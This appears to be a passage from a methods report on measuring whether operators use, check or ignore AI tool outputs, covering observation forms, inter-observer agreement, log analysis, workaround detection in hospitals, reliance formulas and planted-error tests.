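A caseworker might read a report about two children and say that the family needs a visit. She opens the risk score, which is 4 out of 20. Then she phones the school and learns there is also a baby at home, so she changes the number of children from two to three. The score rises to 9, and she orders the visit.

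The observer notes that the judgement was stated before the output appeared, describes the phone call under "checks", and records both entries and both scores. The new entry is more accurate, so this looks like a correction, but the caseworker may have phoned the school hoping to find something that would raise the score. The form has no box for "input gaming" because that depends on a motive the observer can't see. She can ask about the motive when the caseworker pauses, and record the answer in the caseworker's own words.

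"Couldn't tell" is an important option. Without it, an observer who didn't see where the operator was looking would have to guess, and anyone analysing the forms later couldn't distinguish guesses from observations. If many forms have this answer, the observers need a better seat or the organisation needs another method.

The review meeting would also have to change. LOSA's reviewers delete errors that don't correspond to a written procedure. On the proposed form, they would keep every check and mark whether a procedure required it, because the audit is meant to find informal checks that no procedure requires. At least one reviewer should be an operator, who may recognise a routine that a manager has never heard of.

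Observers also need a rule about when to intervene, and LOSA trainers spend a good deal of time on this. In the maintenance trial, observers stepped in if they saw a risk of injury or damage, and told the engineer afterwards about any omitted task that might affect the aircraft's safety. An observer in a child-welfare office should speak up if a caseworker is about to close a case because of a score that belongs to another family. The observer should then mark the form as interrupted, since nobody will know whether the caseworker would have noticed the error in time.

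### Agreement between observers

A count of informal checks is useful only if different observers would count the same things. To test this, two observers can watch the same decisions and fill in their forms separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions they agree on, but this can be misleading because they would sometimes agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for chance:

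κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two observers watch 100 decisions. Both record an informal check in 10 of them, neither does in 80, and only one does in the remaining 10 (five for each observer). They agree on 90 per cent of decisions.

Each observer recorded a check in 15 per cent of decisions. If they had done so at random, both would have recorded a check in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of decisions, and neither would have in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 per cent. They would therefore have agreed by chance in 74.5 per cent of decisions, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Researchers often treat a value of about 0.6 as acceptable, but this is only a convention.

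Rare behaviour is a harder test of whether observers agree. Suppose the two observers watch 100 decisions. Both record the operator changing an input after a result in one decision, neither records a change in 95, and each records two changes that the other doesn't. Their agreement rises to 96 per cent, but kappa falls to about 0.31. The low value reflects a real problem, since they agreed on only one of the five decisions where either recorded a change. An audit report should give those raw numbers as well as kappa, which is unstable when it depends on so few cases.

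When two observers disagree, the remedy depends on the cause. If one saw a phone call and the other was looking at her notes, they need practice or better seats. If both saw the call but only one counted it as a check, they need a clearer definition of a check. Observers can practise on a written account or a video, though a written account tests only how they classify events, because someone else has already noticed the events for them.

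The maintenance trial illustrates this limit. After two days of training, the observers coded a sample account, and the researchers measured their consistency with Cronbach's alpha rather than kappa. The researchers considered the result, 0.6, satisfactory for exploratory work but the minimum acceptable. Alpha shows whether scores rise and fall together, so an observer who consistently records more errors than her colleagues doesn't lower it. The researchers recommended a third day of training and another consistency test after each observer's first real observation.

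Even trained observers will differ a little in their judgments. ICAO has LOSA observers cover several types of aircraft, partly to compare operations. Observers of an AI tool should likewise rotate between teams. If the strictest observer watches only one team, that team may appear to take more shortcuts than the others.

### How many cases to observe

An organisation can work out in advance how many cases its observers need to watch to have a good chance of seeing a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is:

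1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 2 per cent of cases, the observers have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 150 cases, because the chance that none of them shows it is 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 per cent. For a behaviour that occurs in one case in 200, they would need about 600 cases to have the same chance.

By the same calculation, if observers watch 150 independent cases and never see an operator change an input after a result, they can be 95 per cent confident that operators do so in less than about 2 per cent of cases, but they can't conclude that it never happens.

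But cases from the same operator aren't independent. Someone who ignores the score in one case is more likely than her colleagues to ignore it in the next. The within-operator correlation measures this on a scale that normally runs from 0, where her cases are no more alike than anyone else's, to 1, where she does the same thing every time. With m cases per operator and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is:

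n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the observers watch 10 cases from each of 15 operators and the correlation is 0.2. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 150 cases carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Spreading the same number of cases over more operators reduces the loss. The last column of the table gives the approximate margin of error for a behaviour that occurs in 20 per cent of cases.

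| Operators | Cases each | Total cases | Effective cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 54 | ± 11 points |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 83 | ± 9 points |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 107 | ± 8 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | ± 6 points |

Replacing 150 with 54 in the first formula lowers the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of cases from 95 to about 66 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the adjustment applies to the precision of an average, and the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once depends on how it is distributed among operators. Suppose one operator in ten changes inputs in a fifth of her cases and the others never do. The overall rate is again 2 per cent, and the correlation is about 0.18. Observing ten cases from each of 15 randomly chosen operators would give a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one change, compared with 95 per cent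 for one case from each of 150 operators.

ICAO recommends that airlines observe about 50 randomly selected crews for a large fleet and about 30 for a smaller one, and it treats anything below 25 as a set of case studies. A second flight with the same crew doesn't count towards the total, which avoids most of the problem of correlated cases. Whether data from 50 crews are "statistically valid", as ICAO calls them, depends on the question. Observing 50 crews once each gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs on a fifth of flights, and only a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least once a behaviour that occurs on 2 per cent.

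The number of observers depends on how many cases each can cover. In ICAO's example, an airline wants to observe 100 domestic flights, and each observer covers two a day for ten days. The airline needs five observers, because the four that ICAO concludes are enough would cover only 80 flights. Klinect and colleagues try to limit each observer to 15 flights to prevent fatigue, which would raise the number to seven. A caseworker's decision takes far less time than a flight, so one observer could see several in a morning.

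The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and an organisation should replace it with an estimate from its own first observations. To make that estimate, it must know which cases came from the same operator. In the maintenance trial, the records were so anonymous that the researchers couldn't tell whether they had observed anyone twice. The proposed form therefore uses a random code for each operator, and someone outside the organisation should keep the list that connects codes to names.

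## What do interaction logs show, and what do they miss?

An interaction log can cover every decision operators have made in a system, including those made at night or before the study was planned, whereas observers may watch only a few hundred. But the log contains only the events that someone set the software to record, often for security, billing or repairs. Researchers have to infer from these events what operators did with an AI tool's output.

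### What a log entry holds

An entry in an event log usually has at least an activity, the case it belongs to and a time, as Beerepoot and colleagues explain. It may also identify the person and include a value. The entries for one case, in order, are called a trace. Here is an invented trace from a child-welfare office where the tool recommends a visit for any score of 10 or more:

| Time | Case | User | Event | Value |
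|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | 5181 | C7 | Report opened | |
| 14:02:11 | 5181 | System | Score calculated | 4 |
| 14:06:30 | 5181 | C7 | Score opened | 4 |
| 14:06:33 | 5181 | C7 | Score closed | |
| 14:13:05 | 5181 | C7 | Decision saved | Visit |

The log shows that the caseworker had the score open for three seconds and, six and a half minutes later, ordered a visit that the tool didn't recommend. It records nothing in between, when she may have phoned the school, read a paper file or taken a break.

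The simplest measure is whether the operator opened the output, but it doesn't work for output that appears automatically, like the bone-age estimates at the US hospital.

Time on screen is the interval between opening and closing the output. Three seconds is enough to read a number but not a page of reasons, so a very short time can rule out careful reading. A long time is weaker evidence that the operator read carefully, because she may have left the window open while she answered the phone.

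An agency can count overrides by tallying the reasons staff enter or by comparing each decision with the score. The caseworker in the example entered no reason, so her override would show up only in the comparison. But the comparison also counts decisions by people who never opened the score and so didn't knowingly depart from it.

If the tool writes a draft, the log may keep both the draft and the final text. Suppose an AI note-taking tool drafts 300 words about a patient's visit and the doctor changes 15 of them, or 5 per cent. This percentage treats all words alike, so deleting "no" from "no chest pain" counts as one word in 300. If she changes nothing, the draft may have been accurate, or she may not have read it.

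### Counting the cases in which nobody used the tool

A tool's own log often begins when somebody opens the tool, so it has no entries for the cases in which nobody did. Suppose two teams of caseworkers each open the score for 60 reports in a week:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the score opened | 60 | 60 |
| Reports received | 80 | 150 |
| Reports for which the tool was unavailable | 5 | 0 |
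| Eligible reports | 75 | 150 |
| Use as a share of eligible reports | 80% | 40% |

The tool's log can provide only the first row, where the teams look identical. To complete the table, a researcher needs a list of every report from the agency's case-management system. She matches the two sets of records by case number. If a report has no match, nobody opened its score. She then removes the reports for which the tool was unavailable, which leaves 15 unopened scores in Team A and 90 in Team B. These are cases of silent non-use if nobody recorded a reason for not opening them. The total would be higher if it included scores that people opened and disregarded.

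The override rate also depends on the denominator. If Team B recorded six overrides, they make up 10 per cent of the reports in which someone opened the score, but 4 per cent of all eligible reports. A manager who sees the lower figure might conclude that the team nearly always agrees with the tool, when the team hasn't opened most of the scores.

Eligibility can be hard to define. Suppose a doctor has 100 appointments in a week and uses an AI note-taking tool in 40. If 20 of the others were phone calls the tool couldn't record, and another ten were with patients who refused to be recorded, she used it in 40 of 70 eligible visits, or 57 per cent. But a doctor who dislikes the tool could tick "patient declined" without asking the patient. The clinic would exclude that visit from the count of eligible visits, which would hide her non-use. The clinic could check whether some doctors report far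 more refusals than colleagues with similar patients.

Counting active users avoids the question of eligibility but provides even less information. A doctor who uses the tool once a week and one who uses it in every visit would both count as active, as they would have on the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot dashboard.

For AI coding agents, which can write and run code themselves, rates calculated from logs should include in the denominator the actions the user never had to approve. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and asks permission for 100 of them, and the engineer approves 95. The approval rate is 95 per cent, but she has allowed the other 900 to run automatically, so she decided on only a tenth of the agent's actions. If she later lets the agent run everything without asking, her approvals will fall to zero, although she has given it more freedom. Interruptions are also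 ambiguous, because an engineer who never stops the agent may be watching closely and finding nothing wrong, or may not be watching at all.

### Network traffic as a record of AI use

An organisation has no log of what its staff do with public chatbots, but it may be able to see when their devices connect to one. Hu, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens*, tried this with students on a graduate engineering course. For three weeks, the students used a VPN that routed their internet traffic through the researchers' server. The server recorded which service each device contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged, but not the prompts or answers.

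The 203 devices made 27.2 million connections, 4.9 per cent of them to AI services. That percentage doesn't measure how much of their time or work students did with AI, because loading one web page can create many connections. The data also didn't include a list of assignments for which students could have used AI, so it can show that they used a chatbot on a certain evening, but not how often they chose to work without one.

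It was also hard to decide what counted as AI use. Google had added Gemini summaries to ordinary search results, so the researchers initially treated traffic to google.com as a sign of AI use. One device made 80,531 connections that they classed as Gemini and 15,371 to ChatGPT. They left Gemini out of their usage totals to avoid counting ordinary searches, but this also excluded students who had deliberately used Gemini. Employers will have the same difficulty because software companies are adding AI to search engines, word processors and email, so someone who looked up a train time might appear in the log as an AI user.

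Hu and colleagues grouped connections into sessions, most of which lasted only a few minutes. In their main analysis, a session ended after five minutes without activity, but in their discussion of limitations they give the gap as ten minutes. Two prompts seven minutes apart would be two sessions under the first rule and one under the second. They also say in one place that they checked other thresholds and in another that they did not, so the session lengths are less certain than the overall pattern.

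Average daily use rose from about one hour to more than seven hours per active device around the final exams, yet few of the students interviewed reported using AI more. The researchers take this as evidence that people don't notice or disclose changes in their habits. They may be right, but they interviewed only 18 students and, to protect privacy, couldn't match answers to devices. Seven hours a day is also surprisingly long given that most sessions were short, and some of it may have been background traffic from pages students had left open.

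Although the recording was passive, ten of the 18 students said they had changed their behaviour online because of it. Students could also switch off the VPN whenever they wanted, so a gap in the record could mean that a student was asleep, had lost the connection or preferred not to be recorded. An employer's data would be even less complete if staff could use chatbots on their own phones.

### Searching for unusual cases with SWORD

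Process mining uses logged events to reconstruct the steps taken in each case. Researchers can compare those steps with the official description of the process and treat differences as possible workarounds. However, *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a case study of a small or medium-sized company, found that this is difficult when the official description is incomplete. It also found that people still have to interpret the differences.

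Another approach is to look for unusual cases. Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues introduced a framework for this, SWORD (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection), in *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*. It has 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. The researchers took 16 from earlier work on process mining and derived six from 81 workarounds that fieldworkers had found in Dutch healthcare.

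Eight patterns concern which activities occur and in what order, three concern data, five concern people and six concern time. The table gives one pattern of each kind, with a hospital example and an untested suggestion for how it might apply to an AI tool.

| Pattern | In a hospital | With an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| An activity is missing | The log has no second check of a medicine | An operator saves a decision without opening the score |
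| A value changes between events | Staff move an appointment after a double booking | An answer changes after the score appears |
| One person carries out all the activities | One nurse registers both checks of a medicine | One colleague opens the scores and saves the decisions for the whole team |
| The time between activities is unusual | A nurse measures several patients, then enters all the results together | An operator opens 40 scores in two minutes at the end of a shift |

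An operator who changes an answer may be correcting it or gaming the input, and it takes further tests to tell which. Opening 40 scores in two minutes is easier to interpret, especially if the operator had already made the decisions.

Of the 22 patterns, 13 require no knowledge of how the department works, while the other nine require specific information. For example, a researcher can search for emergency patients with too few pain scores only if she knows that each patient should have at least two before discharge. Researchers can use these nine patterns to track a workaround that someone has already described, but not to discover a new one.

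Even simple patterns require careful data preparation. To find nurses who entered several patients' measurements together, van der Waal and colleagues first removed consecutive entries by the same nurse for the same patient. Otherwise, a nurse who recorded one patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure would have appeared to be saving up work from several patients.

### One week at a hospital in Utrecht

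The group then tested SWORD more fully at the University Medical Center Utrecht. They used a week of data from the emergency department, with 7,764 events in 341 cases, and from a ward for patients with diseases of the brain's blood vessels, with 2,148 events in 31 cases. The data were good enough for nine of the 13 patterns. They couldn't use the duration of each activity, for example, because the log didn't have both a start and an end time.

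For most patterns, the researchers ranked cases by how far they were from the average, measured in standard deviations:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Emergency department staff logged the doctor's visit an average of 36 minutes after the patient arrived, with a standard deviation of 101 minutes. In the top-ranked cases, the average delay was 71 hours, or 4,260 minutes, which gives a z-score of (4,260 − 36) / 101, or about 42. A four-hour delay would have a z-score of about 2.

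The ranking only identifies unusual cases, so the researchers asked one doctor from each department to judge whether the highest-ranked ones contained a workaround. The emergency doctor said that patients always left within 24 hours, so a stay of more than three days in the log probably meant that the paperwork was delayed.

He or she also knew how such records arose. Staff couldn't discharge a patient in the software until they had completed certain checks, even irrelevant ones, such as a pain score for someone who came in with breathing trouble. On busy shifts, staff sent the patient home anyway. They moved the record to a list of patients elsewhere in the hospital, labelled it "Administrative" and completed the checks later.

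Another clue was that there was no record of a nurse seeing the patient. Sometimes the patient had never been in the emergency department. New patients were difficult to register at weekends except through that department, so staff recorded them as admitted there to get a patient number and assigned them directly to a ward.

The test found 11 kinds of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward, and it took far less of the staff's time than fieldwork. It can't show what proportion of workarounds SWORD finds, because the researchers had no independent list of workarounds for the same week. The two doctors also found it harder to judge traces that involved only other staff, so a nurse might have recognised workarounds that the doctors missed.

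### Shortcuts at the wrong end of the ranking

The ranking is better at finding long delays than shortcuts. A delay can't be less than zero, so the lowest possible z-score for seeing a doctor in Utrecht was (0 − 36) / 101, or about −0.4. Even a patient whom staff marked as seen at the moment of arrival would not rank near the top. The researchers noticed few unusually low values in their rankings and suggested that more advanced statistics might help.

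This is a serious weakness for studying AI tools, because silent non-use may look like an unusually short event. Suppose caseworkers keep the score open for an average of 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40. A one-second viewing has a z-score of about −0.5, while a window left open by mistake for ten minutes has a z-score of 14.5. The expert would spend the interview reviewing windows that people forgot to close. A researcher could list the shortest times separately, or convert the times to logarithms before ranking them, which gives very short times more weight.

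SWORD also produces false alarms. Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the LongSWORD*, applied it to a German manufacturer of pressure-relief equipment and a distributor of fuel and industrial gases. Of the 21 patterns that flagged something, only eight led to workarounds that people who knew the work confirmed, seven out of 15 at the manufacturer and one out of six at the distributor. The other 13 led to false alarms. Some of these came from rare exceptions that the company allowed. The analysis also turned up test data that someone had left in the live system.

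These figures are counts of patterns, not individual orders or invoices, so they don't show how likely a particular flagged case is to be a workaround. But they are a good reason not to discipline an operator just because her case ranked highly. False alarms may be more common with AI tools, since operators are often supposed to use judgement and unusual clients need unusual decisions.

### Searching for workarounds already known from fieldwork

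Beerepoot and colleagues started with the 51 workarounds found in fieldwork instead of looking for anything unusual. They and a team of hospital staff selected eight, including the early malnutrition screenings. They wrote a rule for each of the eight.

The researchers detected all eight workarounds in the logs, but they had chosen these eight from 51 partly because the necessary data existed. The result therefore doesn't show that logs can reveal every workaround, or that they can reveal only eight of the 51. The researchers then asked eight nurses who represented the wards whether they recognised the workarounds and why they used them, and six replied.

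One of the eight closely resembles overriding an AI tool. Nurses gave each patient a malnutrition score from 0 to 7, and the software advised them to order a dietician consultation if the score was 3 or more. The researchers searched for consultations after lower scores and found, for example, a patient who had scored 1 and had a consultation planned the next day. Nurses explained that the score left out other reasons to see a dietician. A patient who can't swallow and needs tube feeding may score below 3 but still benefits from a dietician's advice.

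An agency with an AI risk score could use the same rule to find caseworkers who order a visit after a low score. Auditors who checked only whether staff followed the recommendation in high-scoring cases would miss these decisions. But the rule misses a nurse who orders a consultation because of swallowing problems when the score happens to be 5. She may have ignored the score, but her logged decision agrees with it.

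Another workaround was to write results on paper and enter them later. Nurses were supposed to measure patients' vital signs before 9 a.m. and enter them immediately. In one case, the log gave 8:00 as the time of measurement and 11:04 as the time of entry. Nurses said they used paper first because they were under pressure before the doctors' rounds and there weren't enough portable computers.

The software recorded the time of entry automatically, but nurses typed the time of measurement themselves. If a nurse measured a patient at 9:30 and typed 8:00, the rule would classify a late measurement as late data entry. A similar problem would arise if caseworkers had to enter the time at which they first considered a risk score. Researchers should find out which times the software records and which ones operators enter from memory.

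Some rules can identify a suspicious group of cases but not which cases in it are suspicious. Nurses could place a one-time medication order without a doctor in an emergency, but some did so when the doctor was merely unavailable. The log didn't show which situations were emergencies, so the researchers compared each ward's one-time orders with its total medication orders and flagged wards where the proportion was unusually high. Their example was an order for morphine at 16:42, but nothing distinguished that order from one placed in a real emergency. A ward's proportion may also be high because it has more emergencies than others, so a high proportion is a reason to talk to the ward's nurses.

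Even a rule that measures compliance needs the right denominator. If the hospital searched only for malnutrition screenings after admission, it would wrongly count patients screened earlier as unscreened. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI tool if a supervisor opened the scores each morning and read them out at a meeting. Logs from the caseworkers' accounts would show no use, although all the caseworkers had heard the scores.

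### Calls, paper and conversation

The Utrecht researchers knew from interviews that nurses sometimes phone the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription has arrived instead of checking the system. Neither the call nor the answer appears in the log, so better statistics wouldn't help. Beerepoot and colleagues also cite work by Outmazgin and Soffer, who sorted workarounds into six general types and considered only four of them detectable with process mining.

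People sometimes do work that the log doesn't record. At a urology clinic, a nurse was supposed to ask a colleague to check a medicine and its dose, and then register the check. Van der Waal and colleagues report that nurses did the check aloud but didn't register it because that took too long. An auditor reading the log would conclude that they had skipped the check. Elsewhere, one nurse sometimes registered both checks, so a complete record doesn't prove that two people did the check.

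These studies mostly concern ordinary information systems, which store data or guide a sequence of tasks. Their findings about phone calls, paper and conversation should apply equally to AI tools, because those findings depend on where people do the work, not on how the software produces its output.

The detection rules are less certain to work for AI tools. Many of the hospital workarounds changed the order or timing of events that staff recorded anyway, whereas an operator can disregard an AI tool's output without changing any recorded event. However, some AI tools keep every prompt, answer and draft, which could reveal an operator asking the same question twice or rejecting several versions of a text. These records are much more detailed than most of the hospital logs, but they still miss what the operator does away from the screen.

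### When workarounds make the log wrong

Workarounds can make a log inaccurate, though analysts usually assume it is at worst incomplete. *Workarounds as a Cause of Mismatches in Business Processes* (Bartelheimer, Löhr and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 workarounds in four organisations and found that they can cause mismatches between the recorded events and the actual work. The Utrecht patients, for example, were recorded in the emergency department without going there.

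The German manufacturer had a similar problem with urgent orders. Staff were so pressed for time that they did the work first and documented it afterwards. Löhr and colleagues explain that if staff left all the documentation until the end, every timestamp for that order was wrong. Anyone using the log to time the production steps would have measured how quickly staff filled in the records instead.

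A target for AI use could distort a log in the same way. If managers require caseworkers to open 90 per cent of scores, some may decide their cases as usual and open the scores afterwards. The agency would meet its target without the scores affecting any of those decisions. A researcher can detect this by counting only the scores that caseworkers opened before saving their decisions. But caseworkers who learn about the new measure could open the score first and ignore it.

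Löhr and colleagues point out that methods based on variation can't find a workaround so common that it has effectively replaced the official process. If nine out of ten caseworkers close the score within a second, the few who spend a minute reading it will be at the top of the ranking, and an expert might waste time explaining why they are so slow. To find these workarounds, the researchers propose tracking whether measures of the whole process, such as cost or completion time, change over the months.

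Logs are well suited to studying how workarounds change because they can go back many years. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a large teaching hospital. Some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. The researchers used historical documents to identify incidents that might explain the changes. They concluded that staff seemed to adopt workarounds because of individual needs, rather than all copying one person's discovery.

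Few organisations will have 13 years of comparable data on an AI tool, because the tool itself changes. If an update makes the score appear automatically, recorded openings may jump to 100 per cent or stop overnight, depending on what the software counts as an opening, even if operators work exactly as they did before. The researcher needs to know when the software, procedures and logging changed before she can attribute a sudden shift to operators.

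## How can one tell whether an output was used, checked or ignored?

When a caseworker orders the visit that a risk score recommends, the recorded decision is the same whether the caseworker followed the score, checked it by phoning the school, or decided without looking at it.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what operators would decide without the output, or how they respond when it is wrong.

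### Estimating reliance from agreement

Operators can agree with a tool in 90 per cent of cases without relying on it heavily, because many cases are clear enough that they would have reached the same answer without it.

Let *a* be the rate at which operators would agree with the output if they never saw it. Let *r* be the share of cases in which they adopt the output outright, whatever they would have decided themselves. In the other cases they decide for themselves, and agree at the rate *a*. The observed agreement, *q*, is then:

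q = r + (1 − r)a

Solving for *r* gives:

r = (q − a) / (1 − a)

If *a* is 85 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent, *r* is 5/15, or one third. If *q* is also 85 per cent, *r* is zero, because operators would agree with the tool that often even without looking at it.

Without the tool, operators' decisions would differ from its output in 15 cases out of 100, and with the tool they differ in ten. The output has therefore changed five decisions, a third of the 15 it could have changed.

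*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that someone follows an AI recommendation that differs from their own judgment. The definition excludes cases where the two agree, because following the AI and ignoring it would lead to the same decision. In the example, this probability is also one third.

### How the estimate can go wrong

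The formula assumes that operators are as likely to adopt the output when they would have agreed with it anyway as when they wouldn't, but they may turn to it mainly in hard cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and operators working unaided would agree with the tool in 95 per cent of the easy cases and 75 per cent of the hard ones, so the average is still 85. Operators ignore the tool in the easy cases and adopt its output in 40 per cent of the hard ones. Agreement in the hard cases rises to 85 per cent, and overall agreement to 90. The formula gives one third again, but operators adopted the output in only 20 per cent of all cases. One third is still the correct level of reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, so that definition is the safer way to interpret *r*.

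The formula also assumes that the output never turns operators against its recommendation. If they distrust the tool and agree with it in only 82 per cent of cases, *r* is −20 per cent, which is impossible for a share and shows that an assumption has failed. The failure is harder to spot if, in 100 decisions, the output leads operators to switch to its recommendation in eight and away from it in three. The net change is five, as before, so the formula would miss some of the tool's influence.

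The value of *a* has to come from comparable cases. An agency might use decisions from before the tool arrived, but the mix of cases may have changed since then, or operators may have learned from years of seeing scores to judge cases as the tool does. A small error in *a* can change *r* a lot. With observed agreement of 90 per cent, *r* is one half if *a* is 80 per cent and one sixth if it is 88. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If a researcher estimates *a* at 85 per cent and agreement at 90 per cent, each from 400 independent cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *r* runs from about 3 to 54 per cent.

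Even an accurate estimate doesn't distinguish checking from blind acceptance. A caseworker who was about to close a case might see a high score, phone the school, hear about an injury and order a visit. The formula counts this as adopting the output, though she would have closed the case if the school had reassured her.

### Asking for a judgement first

The software can hide the output until the operator has saved her own judgement, then show it and let her revise that judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes this sequence of initial decision, AI advice and final decision. If 850 of 1,000 first judgements match the output, and operators switch to the output in 50 of the other 150 cases, the level of reliance is one third. The researcher can also see when operators who first agreed with the output later moved away from it.

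If an observer records each person's judgement before they see the AI's advice, and the correct answer later becomes known, she can work out whether the changes they made after seeing the advice helped. She can also calculate how often people who were initially wrong switched to a correct recommendation. The conventional measure doesn't show this because it compares only the advice with the final decision. It counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand.

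Following the tool more often doesn't always lead to better decisions. Two caseworkers may each follow it in 50 of the 150 cases where they disagree with it, one choosing mostly cases where the tool is right and the other choosing almost at random. They rely on it equally, but the first makes better decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss caused by relying on the tool too much or too little and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

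Their framework assumes that people consult the recommendation before they decide. At work, an operator who keeps her first judgement may have considered and rejected the output, or may not have read it.

Asking for a first judgement also changes the work. An operator who has to commit herself may think harder than usual, or may enter anything just to see the output quickly. The agency could ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases and compare how often the final decision matches the output in those cases and in the rest. If they match in 86 per cent of cases with a first judgement and 90 per cent of cases without one, and there are enough cases to rule out chance, asking has probably changed how much operators rely on the tool.

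### Withholding outputs at random

Another way to estimate *a* is to calculate a score for every case but, in a random sample of cases, hide it until the operator has saved her decision. Agreement with the hidden scores gives *a*, and agreement with the displayed scores gives *q*. Because the sample is random, the two groups of cases should be similar. With 400 hidden scores, 3,600 displayed ones and the same agreement rates as before, the confidence interval for *r* would run from about 14 to 48 per cent.

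Operators will notice that the score is missing. They may take more care than usual or ask a colleague, so the estimate describes how they decide when they know they have no score.

Whether it is acceptable to withhold an output depends on what people know about the tool and what is at stake. A hospital shouldn't hide a proven warning of a heart attack to find out whether doctors use it. Withholding a score with no proven benefit is easier to justify, particularly if the software shows it straight after the decision and the operator can still change her mind.

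Organisations can also withhold a tool from some staff to compare results. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) cites a randomised trial in one police department. Officers who used AI to draft reports finished them no faster than officers who wrote their own. The trial shows that a randomised comparison is possible in live police work, although this finding is about time rather than checking.

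### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An accidental fault can show how operators respond to wrong outputs that a researcher could not ethically give them. Allegheny County introduced a child-welfare tool in August 2016, and a fault in the database queries set some inputs to zero, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores, which run from 1 to 20, and compared them with those the call workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

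When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. If they had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. Their choices also seem to have been good. After an investigation, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

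The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls with this label, but only 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake.

The tool seemed to affect decisions. Before it arrived, workers investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified for the label. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. Yet with the tool in place, they investigated these high-risk calls at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers recognised the risk from other information, though they may have ignored the score in these calls.

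These results are hard to reconcile. If the displayed score caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, one would expect workers to have investigated high-risk calls less often when the score was far too low. There may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference, or the tool's arrival may have prompted workers to study families' records more closely, but the decisions alone can't show which explanation is right.

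The workers could also consult the correct records and had learned to make these decisions without a score, advantages that other operators may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Tests with AI-written drafts in 2025 were less encouraging, though correcting a draft is a different task from weighing a score.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake placed in a tool's output to see whether operators catch it. If they catch errors only by checking, then:

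catch rate = chance of checking × chance that a check finds the error

If operators catch 60 per cent of planted errors, and checking an output that contains an error reveals it 80 per cent of the time, they must have checked 0.60 / 0.80 = 75 per cent of the outputs with errors.

The researcher has to measure separately what share of errors a check finds, for example by asking operators to check a set of outputs outside their normal work. Operators will probably check more carefully than usual in such a test, which would lead the researcher to underestimate how many outputs they normally check. If operators catch 60 per cent of all errors in their normal work, and their everyday checks find only 65 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check, they checked about 92 per cent of the outputs.

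How well people catch errors also depends on the type of error. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there. Researchers who plant only wrong doses in a test would learn little about whether clinicians notice a missing allergy.

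The calculation fails if operators discard outputs without checking them. Suppose they discard 20 per cent of drafts unread and write their own. They will appear to catch every error in those drafts, so only 40 points of the 60 per cent catch rate come from the 80 per cent of drafts they kept. If checks find 80 per cent of errors, operators checked 0.40 / (0.80 × 0.80) = 62.5 per cent of the drafts they kept, or half of all drafts. The researcher should therefore also record how often operators discard drafts that contain no error.

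Operators may also be more likely to check an output that looks wrong, so the 75 per cent may not apply to ordinary outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this tendency in an AI model that checked AI-drafted financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, by looking up lines in a company's statement. When the model could look up only one line, it chose the line with the error 32 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random choice. An operator may similarly notice that a figure looks odd before she checks it, though the experiment didn't test people.

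### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

In a planted-error test published in 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach virus when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five doctors flagged this last draft.

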